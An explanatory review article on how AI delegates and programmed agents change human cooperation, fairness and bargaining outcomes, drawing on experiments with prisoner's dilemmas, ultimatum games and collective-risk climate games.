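# How AI delegates change cooperation when they bargain and decide for people

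## Social dilemmas, delegates and how cooperation is measured

An AI delegate is a program that makes the moves in a game or negotiation for a person, called the principal, who keeps the gains and bears the losses. Some firms already use delegates. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that agents from the company Pactum negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart and close deals in days that used to take weeks or months. But most of the evidence on how delegates affect cooperation comes from experiments in which people play short games for modest sums, some through a delegate and some by direct play, making each move themselves.

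Experiments conflict on whether machines make people more cooperative. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) set out two opposing hypotheses from earlier experiments. One is that dealing with or through machines makes people more selfish. The other is that it makes them more cooperative by taking revenge and the fear of betrayal out of the decision. Some of this disagreement is probably real, but some of it comes from measurement, because the experiments used different games, types of delegate and measures of cooperation.

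### The games

Under the strict definition in *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), each person in a social dilemma earns more by defecting (making the selfish choice) than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect.

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma with two players. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) uses an online version in which two cooperators get 5 points each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 8. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does: 8 points instead of 5 if the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if the other defects. Two players who care only about their own points will both defect and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating.

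A public-goods game has the same structure for a group. Suppose four people have 10 coins each, and whatever they put into a common pot is doubled and split equally. Each coin put in returns only half a coin to its owner, so keeping it always pays more. But each person leaves with 20 coins if all four contribute everything, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider among three full contributors leaves with 25, and the others with 15. Bartoš and Levely (2023) point out in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that with two players the game reduces to a prisoner's dilemma. They also describe how contributions usually start fairly high and then fall round by round, because many people contribute only if others do, and aim to give slightly less than the group average.

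The stag hunt and the snowdrift game look similar but do not meet Dawes's condition that defecting always pays more. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Getting home is worth *b* to each driver, and clearing the road costs *c*, which they share if both shovel. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the payoffs as *b* − *c*/2 for each driver if both shovel, *b* − *c* for a driver who shovels alone, *b* for a driver who lets the other shovel, and 0 if neither shovels. The table sets *b* at 6 and *c* at 4, and takes its other numbers from Dvorak and colleagues. Each entry is one player's payoff.

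| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, since that yields 8 rather than 5. People hold back because they doubt that the other hunter will cooperate. In the snowdrift game, the best reply is to do the opposite of the other driver. In *The psychology of social dilemmas*, Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) prefer a looser definition of a social dilemma that includes both games, because defection is at least sometimes tempting and everyone loses if everyone defects. Whether both games count as social dilemmas matters less than the fact that a fall in cooperation means something different in each. In the stag hunt, cooperation can collapse without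 anyone becoming more selfish, if people lose confidence in the other side. In the snowdrift game, a player may stop shovelling because the other side has become more reliable.

The dictator game and the ultimatum game are also standard measures of social motives, though neither is a dilemma in the strict sense. In the dictator game, one player divides, say, 10 coins, and the other has to accept the split. Researchers usually read a gift as generosity, although Bartoš and Levely warn that a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow a norm can produce the same gift. In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Rejecting an offer of 2 coins out of 10 costs the responder 2 coins, so rejections measure how much people will pay to refuse an unfair split. Offers are harder to interpret, since a proposer may offer 5 coins out of fairness or because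 an offer of 2 would probably be rejected.

In the trust game, the players move in turn. In the version from Dvorak and colleagues, both players start with 5 points, and the sender may pass 2, which the experimenters triple to 6. If the receiver returns 3, the sender finishes with 6 and the receiver with 8. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with 3 and the receiver with 11. Sending reflects both trust and attitudes to risk, while returning points measures trustworthiness. The game resembles a social dilemma, but the sender's best move depends on what the receiver will do.

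Bargaining over several issues tests another ability, which is finding and dividing gains. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns, and each player's valuation of each colour was private. Suppose Ann values a red chip at 2 cents and a green one at 6, while Ben values red at 5 and green at 3. If Ann gives 7 red chips for 3 green, she gains 4 cents and Ben gains 26, a joint surplus (the total gain to all parties) of 30. If she gives only 4 red for the same 3 green, she gains 10 and Ben 11, and the joint surplus is 21. A contract with a price and a delivery date works much the same way, because each side does best to give ground on whatever it values less.

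### Kinds of delegate

Delegates differ mainly in how much of the decision the principal leaves to them. The most constrained delegates follow a fixed rule. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), participants filled in a table before a ten-round game, and the program followed it exactly. The table specified an opening contribution, a response to each possible average contribution by the others in the previous round, a level of the common account at which the program should switch responses, and a second set of responses to use from then on.

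A principal can also choose a goal or a training set and leave the individual decisions to the machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher reports. Some participants picked one of three example datasets to train the delegate, and others set a dial that ran from maximizing accuracy to maximizing profit. Neither group had to specify any false report. A written prompt to a language model falls between these methods and a rule, because the principal can make it as exact or vague as they like.

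In the most open form of delegation, the delegate decides alone. In the basic version of the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT was given the rules of each game and asked to pretend to be a person, with no input from the principal. A personalized version added the principal's answers to seven either-or questions, such as fairness or efficiency and selfishness or altruism. Principals answered these before seeing the games, so they described their general preferences without telling ChatGPT how to play.

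Studies also differ in whether people can take back control. Players in Zhu and colleagues' study chose on every turn whether to use the AI, which was either an advisor that proposed a move for the human to accept or change, a coach that commented on the human's own proposal, or a delegate that acted by itself. Terrucha's participants could not change their program until the game was over, which made it a commitment, binding them to a course of action before they saw what others did. The encouraging results from group dilemmas cited in Han, Leibo and colleagues' (2026) review of the field, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, come from constrained agents of this sort, which people had programmed or picked from a list. It isn't obvious that those results carry over to a language model with a loose prompt.

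### Three effects in one number

If cooperation falls when people use delegates, the principals may have asked for less of it, the delegates may not have followed their instructions, or the people on the other side may have treated a machine worse than they would have treated a person. Comparing only final outcomes doesn't show which of these happened, so each explanation needs its own comparison.

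To find out whether principals choose differently when they delegate, researchers have to compare the choices of people who play directly with the instructions that similar people give to a delegate that follows them exactly. Researchers must decide at random who delegates, because volunteers may already differ from everyone else. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, describes a programme along these lines by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, planned for 3,200 participants, with separate conditions for direct play, compulsory delegation and optional delegation. In its first results, delegation made people more generous in the dictator game and less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. The dictator result is easier to interpret, because in the other three games a principal may also be reacting to what they expect from the other side.

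A delegate's moves can look very different from its instructions. Terrucha and colleagues found that most delegates contributed at a nearly constant rate, but only 7 of the 176 principals who could choose from five contribution levels, and 9 of the 108 who could choose from three, had programmed a fixed contribution. The rest had written conditional rules that happened to produce steady play in their delegate's group.

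A principal who fills in a table plans everything in advance, while a direct player reacts round by round, perhaps in anger. A difference between them might come entirely from the planning, not the machine. In the strategy method, a player states a response to every possible move by the others before learning the actual one. Direct players who also had to write such a plan would make a fairer control group.

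Testing whether a delegate departs from its instruction requires keeping the instruction fixed while changing who carries it out. Köbis and colleagues gave the same written instructions for the die-roll task to language models and to 975 human agents. As a further check, they gave each kind of agent instructions that principals had written for the other kind. Any difference in conduct that remains under the same instructions comes from the agent. For supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) instead fixes the payoff objective and compares the agent's bargaining with the game-theoretic equilibrium. This measures skill. An agent can bargain very well for a goal its principal doesn't hold, so the comparison doesn't measure instruction fidelity, meaning how closely the delegate's conduct matches what its principal asked for or would have wanted.

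To measure how people respond to someone else's delegate, an experiment must change only who makes the opposing move. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, the published version of their experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) asked each participant for two decisions, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT decided for that person. The money went to a real person in both cases. Participants cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 56% of the time when the other person decided and 49% when ChatGPT did. This is a case of the machine penalty, the drop in cooperation when people believe they face a machine. The design also separates the effect of facing a machine from the effect of the other person choosing to delegate. ChatGPT took over at random in some conditions and by the other person's choice in others, and participants'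 prosocial behaviour did not differ significantly between the two.

In that same game, ChatGPT always cooperated, while people cooperated less with it than with each other. At those rates and with the payoffs above, a principal whose delegate always cooperates earns about 3.0 points on average, and the counterpart earns about 6.5. Two people who each cooperate 56% of the time earn about 4.4 apiece. Delegation therefore raises the pair's total from 8.7 to 9.5, but the principal earns less. Dvorak and colleagues reported an average payoff loss of 6% across their games, but this figure leaves out the effect of the delegate's own decisions because they calculated it by matching human decisions with other human decisions. It isolates the human reaction, as they intended, but does not estimate what happens to someone who delegates.

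These effects can also influence one another, because a principal may choose a delegate for the response it will draw from the other side. The theory of strategic delegation covers such choices.

### Four outcomes

"Better cooperation" can refer to four different outcomes. The first is cooperation itself, measured by how often people choose the cooperative option or how much they give. The second is group success, meaning whether a group reached its target. The third is a fairer division, with a smaller gap between what members take home. The fourth is joint surplus, the sum of everyone's gains regardless of who gets them, which Zhu and colleagues can express as a share of the largest total that the players' valuations allow. A larger surplus can come with a less equal division, as it did in Ann and Ben's two trades. Groups can also reach the same surplus in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs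 Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents built on GPT-4o matched the human surplus, but people tended to favour fair exchanges, while the agents made concessions to get their offers accepted.

The four measures diverged in an experiment by Terrucha and colleagues. Groups of four played a collective-risk dilemma in which they had to put 80 of their 160 coins into a common account or face a 50% chance of losing the rest. When members could give only 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, delegating groups contributed significantly more than direct-play groups, averaging 91.78 coins in the first game. They did not reach the target significantly more often, because their totals varied so widely that many groups could fall short despite the high average. Members of delegating groups also differed more in how many coins they had left.

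The extra generosity didn't increase the joint surplus either. A group that gives exactly 80 coins keeps 80, and one that gives 92 keeps 68. A group that gives 78 has 82 left but an even chance of losing them, so it can expect 41. A group that gives nothing can expect 80, the same as a group that hits the target exactly. At this level of risk, universal cooperation is better than universal defection only for risk-averse people, so the game isn't quite a social dilemma by Dawes's definition if payoffs are counted in expected coins.

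When players could choose from five contribution levels, the effect of delegation depended on how cooperation was measured. Delegates contributed in more rounds than direct players did, but their groups gave no more in total, and only about half of those groups reached the target, compared with 91% of direct-play groups. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an earlier experiment on the same kind of dilemma, in which cooperation and group success both rose under delegation.

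## Why people instruct a delegate differently from how they act themselves

A principal who instructs a delegate sets a policy before the game starts, often for situations that will never arise. People's instructions differ from their own play, even though the payoffs are the same and someone with settled preferences and good foresight would tell the delegate to do what they would have done themselves. In experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, principals gave instructions that were fairer and more cooperative than their own play. Terrucha and Köbis's newer research suggests the same pattern in the dictator game and the opposite in three other games.

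### Deciding in advance

There were good reasons to expect people to instruct a delegate more selfishly than they would act themselves. A delegate puts distance between the principal and the person who bears the consequences, and people tend to treat others worse at a distance. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reviews experiments in which people offered much less money when nobody could identify them, and more to friends than to strangers. Human intermediaries seem to have a similar effect. For instance, drug companies like to raise prices through another firm, and consumers get less angry when they do. Some earlier studies of people who program software agents also supported this expectation. Grosz and colleagues found that people bargained harder through a program, and Elmalech and colleagues found that programmed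 decisions came closer to what game theory recommends. Other studies of such programs found no difference.

But planning ahead could also make people fairer. In the ultimatum game, a responder who sees an offer of 3 coins out of 20 only has to decide about that offer, while one who must answer every possible offer in advance has to decide which are too low, and an even split is an obvious reference point. Research on this procedure, called the strategy method, mostly supports the idea. A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the method led to higher offers and more rejections of unfair ones. Construal-level theory, from psychology, leads to a similar prediction. It holds that people think about remote events more abstractly, so principles should weigh more, and immediate gains less, in a decision made well ahead of time.

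### Fairer offers and more refusals

The group's first test was reported in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), for which De Melo, Marsella and Gratch recruited 194 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant got 20 tickets for a $30 lottery and decided how many to offer someone else, once in an ultimatum game and once in an impunity game. In an impunity game, the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder refuses the offer. Some participants made the offers directly, and others told a computer agent beforehand what to offer, leaving it no discretion.

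Averaged over both games, participants offered 7.09 tickets through an agent and 6.33 directly. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100, so this is fairly weak evidence by itself. The effect is also small compared with the differences between people. Participants a questionnaire classed as cooperators offered 8.01 tickets on average, and the rest offered 5.41.

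The first experiment in the 2018 paper shouldn't count as an independent replication, because it probably uses the 2016 experiment's data with minor changes. Its design, payments and participants' ages all closely match those of the 2016 experiment. Its 197 participants offered an average of 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 directly.

The evidence from responders is stronger. In the 2018 paper's second experiment, 198 participants played the same two games as responders and received offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Direct players accepted 62% of these offers. Those who had programmed an agent, by ticking accept or reject for each possible offer, accepted 39%. This counts against the idea that people reject unfair offers mainly on impulse, because deciding calmly in advance should then have led to fewer rejections. It also counts against the idea that distance makes principals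 less fair. Participants who used an agent felt more distant from their counterpart than direct players did (3.20 versus 2.70 on a seven-point scale), yet they insisted more on a fair split.

A fourth experiment extended this to a negotiation. Ninety-six participants each sold a consignment of phones, bargaining over price, warranty and financing for up to 760 points. The buyer was a script that opened with a deal worth 30 points and never offered more than 160. Some participants bargained directly. The others taught an agent by accepting or countering three example offers for each round. De Melo and colleagues told them that the agent would extrapolate from their answers.

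| Outcome | Through an agent | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a deal | 23% | 44% |
| Fall in demand from first to last round | 80 points | 266 points |
| Demand in the last round | 484 points | 307 points |

De Melo and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of greater concern for fairness, but the training procedure could also explain them. The examples shown to people training an agent included offers from a generous buyer, worth up to 470 points, while people who negotiated directly saw only the stingy offers the script made. Those who trained an agent may have held out because the examples led them to expect better offers.

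These results also show that fairness differs from cooperation as measured in social dilemmas. A rejected offer in the ultimatum game leaves all 20 tickets unclaimed, and a seller who got no deal earned no tickets. Principals in these experiments gave more when they were dividing the money and refused more offers when someone else was, so delegation could raise or lower the joint surplus depending on whether the delegate was making or receiving the offer.

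### The same choices without a machine

If planning ahead causes the effect, it should appear without any agent. The third experiment in the 2018 paper tested this with 300 responders. It added a group who stated in advance how they would answer every possible offer, using a nearly identical screen that did not mention an agent. This group accepted 46% of the unfair offers, compared with 45% for people who programmed an agent and 60% for direct players. The first two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the direct players. For responders, the agent seems to add little or nothing to the effect of deciding early.

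It is less clear that this explains the higher offers. According to the 2018 paper, programming makes people think through every situation that might arise and look for a rule that fits all of them. But proposers who used an agent had only one decision to make. They typed in a single number, as direct proposers did. So either deciding early made people more generous even when there was nothing to plan for, or something else about having an agent did.

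In 2016, de Melo and colleagues suggested that social image helped explain the difference, because an agent is a lasting representation of its owner's values and people want it to reflect well on them. By 2018 they thought this unlikely, because participants were anonymous and met each counterpart at most once. Both conditions had also held in the 2016 experiment. Anonymity also doesn't rule out that people may care how they look to themselves.

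The strategy method, in which people state their choices in advance, has had less consistent effects in social dilemmas than in bargaining. De Melo and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandts and Charness that found no difference between this method and direct play in either the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, has the same structure as the snowdrift game. De Melo and colleagues also cite work by Azaria and colleagues on a game of trust and revenge, in which people who programmed agents trusted as much as direct players did and took slightly more revenge. Neither result suggests that planning ahead makes people more cooperative in every setting.

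### Programming a car to cooperate

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch then studied a true social dilemma in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), a series of experiments with 1,225 participants. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played a four-person prisoner's dilemma about air conditioning. Participants chose whether the air conditioning in their simulated car would be on for their own comfort or off for the sake of the environment whenever the car stopped. Half made the choice when the car stopped, and half programmed the car beforehand. They played ten rounds, and everyone in a group chose at the same time without communicating.

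*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), a later paper by the same group, gives an example of the payoffs in a dilemma of this kind. Four drivers get 8 points each if all defect and 16 each if all cooperate. A lone cooperator gets 4 while the other three get 12 each. This is the public-goods game from the previous section with 8 coins per person instead of 10, so cooperating lowers a driver's own score by 4 points, whatever the others do, and raises each of the other drivers' scores by 4.

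Participants left the air conditioning off significantly more often when they programmed the car than when they drove it. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch explains that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect the opposite. In a later Chinese experiment, reported in *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, people who programmed a vehicle in advance also cooperated more than people who decided directly.

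The explanation had changed again by 2019. De Melo and colleagues proposed that programming makes selfish short-term rewards stand out less when people decide. Follow-up experiments with larger samples found the same gap, and evidence that a weaker focus on short-term reward caused it. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone feeling hot. Participants were at a computer, so the rewards that stood out less must have been the points or the thought of comfort.

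Some variations in these experiments also helped rule out other explanations. The gap persisted when participants could change their program at any time, so it didn't depend on commitment. It persisted whether the other players cooperated or competed, which makes it hard to attribute to optimism about them. It also appeared in an abstract version of the game with no cars, so it wasn't only due to people wanting to look green.

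Salience also fits the bargaining results better than the two earlier explanations do. A proposer gives up tickets by offering more, and a responder gives up tickets by refusing an offer of 2 as unfair. If the tickets stand out less, both choices become easier, even without a set of cases to think through or an audience to impress. Salience can't easily explain a game in which delegation makes people less cooperative.

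### The opposite result

Terrucha and Köbis found three such games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Their programme was preregistered, meaning that they fixed the design and analysis before collecting the data. Principals had full control over the delegate's instructions, whether they wrote its rules, set its goal, chose its training data or wrote its prompt. RC Trust reports the direction of the first results but not the rates, so it is too early to say whether the falls in cooperation are large.

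The two research programmes directly contradict each other only on the prisoner's dilemma. De Melo and colleagues found that four-person groups playing ten rounds cooperated more when they programmed a car, while Terrucha and Köbis's participants cooperated less when they delegated to an AI. People gave more through a delegate in both the dictator game and the impunity game, which are similar because the other side can't reduce what the proposer keeps. The programmes can't be compared on the stag hunt or the snowdrift game, which de Melo and colleagues didn't study in these papers.

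People gave more in the dictator game when they delegated to an AI, which counts against two explanations of how delegation changes behavior. The first, suggested by Elmalech and colleagues' results, is that delegating to an AI makes people more calculating. This would explain the results in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more, but a calculating dictator would give nothing. The second is that people behave worse through a delegate because they feel less responsible for what it does. If that were the main cause, the effect should have been clearest in the dictator game, where the principal alone determines the outcome.

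In the dictator game, unlike the other three, the other person makes no choice. This suggests that delegation changed what principals expected from the other side. They may have become more pessimistic. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that participants in a related setting wrongly believed artificial agents would contribute less than people. It might also matter whether principals picture a person behind the opposing machine. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,198 participants in which people cared substantially more about a machine's payoff when they knew that a human would receive it.

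Terrucha and Köbis found less cooperation in both the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Pessimism about the other side can't fully explain this if people care only about their own points. With the payoffs tabulated in the previous section, a player who wants the most points should hunt the stag if the other hunter has a better than even chance of cooperating, and should shovel snow if the other driver has a worse than even chance. A principal who becomes more pessimistic should therefore cooperate less in the stag hunt but more in the snowdrift game.

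The pattern makes sense if many people cooperate only when they expect others to, as people often do in public-goods games. In the snowdrift game, such a person stops shovelling when they expect the other driver to stay in the car, even if that means not getting home. Pessimism about others would then lower cooperation in all three games without changing giving in the dictator game. This seems the best available explanation for the fall in cooperation, but it needs a direct test that asks principals and direct players, before they choose, what they expect the other side to do.

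It could also help to reconcile the results of the two prisoner's dilemmas. Over ten rounds with the same group, people learn how the others behave and have time to correct false beliefs about them, which they can't do in a single round. If Terrucha and Köbis's participants had less chance to learn, their instructions would depend more on what they assumed about the others. One-shot play can't be the only difference, since people also made fairer choices through agents in one-shot bargaining games. But assumptions about the other side matter far more in a prisoner's dilemma than in an impunity game.

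Delegates may also disrupt cooperation in repeated games, which often depends on reciprocity, with each player giving way because the other did so last time. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people in pairs steer remote-controlled robotic cars through a repeated coordination problem. They found that reciprocity could collapse when people left the decision to a safety system. The effect differed between automatic braking and automatic steering, and Shirado and colleagues suggest that it depends on whether the system supports the driver's decision or replaces it. These drivers hadn't chosen a policy for the car, unlike De Melo's participants, some of whom could also reprogram the car in response to what others did.

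The effect of the type of delegate is harder to assess, because De Melo's participants mostly specified the exact move, while Terrucha and Köbis's delegates ranged from fixed rules to language models. A principal who picks a training set or writes a prompt has to guess how the delegate will interpret it, so less cooperative outcomes may partly reflect that interpretation. Comparing the prisoner's dilemma results for each type of delegate would settle much of this. If cooperation also fell among principals who wrote exact rules, the interpretation of vague instructions couldn't be the cause. Training an AI doesn't by itself seem to make people selfish, at least in bargaining. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people in an ultimatum game gave up money to make an AI fairer when their choices were used to train it.

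Differences in presentation may matter too, even though de Melo's effect persisted in an abstract game. In the Chinese experiment, participants who could modify the system's settings cooperated more when its initial settings were more cooperative. Two studies could therefore get different instructions from similar people just because their delegates had different initial settings. The physical setting may also matter. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, 2025) compared robotic vehicles in a real space with virtual ones, using 240 people in a game of chicken. Realism encouraged reciprocity, but AI assistance made people more self-centred, so a driving scenario alone isn't enough to make people cooperate through machines.

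### When people delegate again

Personal experience affects whether people use a delegate and, as De Melo and colleagues concluded in 2019, how they program it. In the same group's 2021 experiments on collisions, participants could reprogram the car between scenarios, and they were more willing to put the driver at risk to save pedestrians when other drivers did the same. This is compatible with the 2019 finding that programming raised cooperation whatever the others did, because other people's behaviour can raise or lower cooperation for everyone without closing the gap between those who program and those who drive.

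Terrucha and Köbis found that, in all four games, participants were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing for themselves. Participants seem to have treated delegation more as a way to make money than as something they liked or disliked in principle.

The rule is sensible, but it can easily lead people to credit the delegate for a gain that came from the instruction. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section, if half of all counterparts cooperate, a player earns an average of 3 points by cooperating and 5.5 by defecting, with or without a delegate. Someone who cooperates in person and then tells a delegate to defect will see higher earnings when delegating and will probably delegate again, even though defecting in person would have earned the same 5.5 points.

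In the dictator game, by contrast, every extra coin that a principal tells the delegate to give away is a coin less for the principal, so people whom delegation made more generous would earn less. If they choose based on earnings, as Terrucha and Köbis's participants did, they will be the first to go back to playing for themselves. The generosity that appears when everyone has to delegate could then shrink once people are free to choose, while people keep using delegates that defect for as long as those delegates find enough cooperators to exploit.

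## Public goods under risk: delegates commit early but cannot correct course

In a prisoner's dilemma, a delegate always earns its principal more by defecting than by cooperating, but this isn't true in a collective-risk dilemma, where group members may lose everything they keep if they contribute too little. Milinski and colleagues designed the game as a small-scale model of climate change, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes their experiment. Six people got €40 each and had ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund, which would pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If they fell short, they lost whatever they had kept with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. Only about half of the groups succeeded even when the risk was 90%, and Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, note that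 none did at 10%. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst way to fail because members have already contributed nearly as much as they needed to protect the rest of their money.

### Why 50% is a special case

In Terrucha and colleagues' 2025 version, each of the four players starts with 40 coins and can give up to 4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target is 80 coins, so an equal share is 20 coins each, or 2 per round. A player who gives *x* coins in total finishes with 40 − *x* coins if the group reaches the target. If it doesn't, the player finishes with (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) coins on average, where *p* is the risk of loss.

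At 50% risk, giving nothing is worth an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 coins per player, the same as giving half. At 90% risk, giving nothing is worth only 4. The table gives the expected number of coins per player.

| Risk of loss | Everyone gives 20 | Nobody gives anything | Player gives 20 but the group falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 2 |

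The risk also determines how unequal the contributions can be before someone would rather let the group fail. Huynh and colleagues proved that the six-player game, in which the target is also half of the group's money, has only two kinds of equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no player can expect to gain by changing their own total. Either nobody gives anything, or the group hits the target exactly and no player gives more than the risk multiplied by 40 coins. At 90% risk the limit is 36 coins, so one player can cover for another and still be better off than if the group failed. At 50% risk the limit is 20, so four players can reach 80 only if each gives exactly 20. A player who had to give 22 would keep 18, but could expect 20 by giving nothing.

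Terrucha and colleagues set the risk at 50% because failure is more informative there. At 90%, everyone should want to reach the target, so the only problem is coordination. At 50%, a group might fail because its members couldn't coordinate or because they chose to gamble. If totals scatter around 80, groups were probably trying to reach the target, while totals far below 80 suggest that members had given up on it.

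### Delegates at 90% risk

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Elias Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues had already tested delegation at 90% risk, with six players and a target of 120. The participants, mostly university students, came to a laboratory in Brussels.

In one condition, 90 participants each picked one of five ready-made agents. Three of these gave a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. The compensator gave only if the other five players had together given 10 units or less in the previous round, and the reciprocal agent gave only if they had given 10 or more. Participants saw the agents labelled only with letters, so the names could not make one seem kinder than another. In another condition, 48 participants programmed their own agent. They set an opening contribution, a threshold between 0 and 20, and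 a response for when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold. These settings allowed more than 800 different programs.

Groups of ready-made agents reached the target in 13 of 15 games and groups of programmed agents in 7 of 8, compared with 8 of 12 when people played directly. Few people who delegated tried to free-ride. Among those who wrote their own program, 31% had it give 2 units every round, 41% had it compensate when others gave too little, and 8% had it give nothing. The study's preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, reports that most people who picked a ready-made agent said they wanted to maximize the group's chance of success rather than their own gain.

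Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the higher success rate mainly to commitment. Direct players often start by giving 2 units, see someone give nothing, and cut their own contributions in response. A principal can't make that cut during the game, and has to think about how the game will end when choosing an agent. This is consistent with de Melo and colleagues' suggestion that short-term rewards stand out less to people who decide in advance.

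The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the percentages make it look. If delegation made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as 20 out of 23 against 8 out of 12 would arise by chance about one time in six. The direct-play groups also came from an earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to delegate or play for themselves. Payoffs varied more among people who delegated. Most participants in both delegation conditions said they would rather play for themselves next time, and Han and colleagues suggest that the unequal payoffs may be the reason.

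Delegates also helped less in groups that contained people. In 16 mixed groups, three people played directly alongside three agents, without knowing which players were agents. The agents came from successful groups in the programming condition, and the researchers hoped they would nudge people into giving more. Only 11 of the 16 groups reached the target, about the same share as in direct play. Choosing successful agents can't have made much difference, because seven of the eight programmed groups had succeeded. Those agents had also been playing with other agents, whose programs were fixed, whereas half the players in a mixed group were people, who could change their minds in frustration. In the groups that failed, people increasingly gave nothing between the fourth and sixth rounds. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 people in those groups believed that the humans had contributed more than the agents,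 although the agents had given very slightly more.

### Delegates at 50% risk

For the much larger 2025 experiment, Terrucha and colleagues recruited 460 people online, in 115 groups. Some groups played directly and others through programmed delegates. Some could give 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, and others could give any whole number from 0 to 4.

Terrucha and colleagues let principals write two strategies and choose when the delegate switches from the first to the second. Suppose a principal, Dan, can contribute 0, 2 or 4 coins each round. He tells his delegate to open with 2. For Strategy 1, he enters 0, 2 and 4 as the replies to average contributions of 0, 2 and 4 by the other players, so the delegate matches their average from the previous round, rounded to the nearest option. Dan can set the switch point anywhere from 0 to 120 coins in the common account. He chooses 60 and enters 0 in every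 box for Strategy 2. His delegate will therefore match the others until the account holds 60 coins and contribute nothing after that.

The switch was meant to let principals aim for the target and react to other players. But Dan has to choose his switch point without knowing what the other three chose, and he can't change it during the game.

Delegating groups gave more than direct-play groups in the first game when they had three options, averaging 91.78 coins, and about as much when they had five. They were not more successful in either case. The rates below are for the first game, and those for delegates are approximate.

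| Condition | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates, three options | 27 | about 3 in 4 |
| Direct play, three options | 22 | 77% |
| Delegates, five options | 44 | about half |
| Direct play, five options | 22 | 91% |

The difference between delegating and direct-play groups is significant only with five options. Direct-play groups succeeded more often with five options than with three, and delegating groups less often, although neither change is significant by itself. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that direct players did well with five options because a selfish player could give 1 coin instead of nothing, which annoys the others less and keeps them contributing. A delegate can't get annoyed, so its group has less to gain from the 1-coin option.

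### How a group can give enough on average and still fail

Suppose that Dan's delegate plays with three others that open with 2 coins and match the average throughout. All four give 2 coins a round, so the account holds 56 coins after seven rounds and 64 after eight, which is past Dan's switch point. In the ninth round, his delegate gives nothing and the others give 2 each, bringing the account to 70. For the last round, each of the other three delegates averages the 2, 2 and 0 coins that its fellow players just gave. The result, 1.33, rounds to 2, the nearest option, so each gives 2 again. The group finishes with 76 coins and may lose everything its members kept. With five options, the average would round to 1 and the group would finish with 73.

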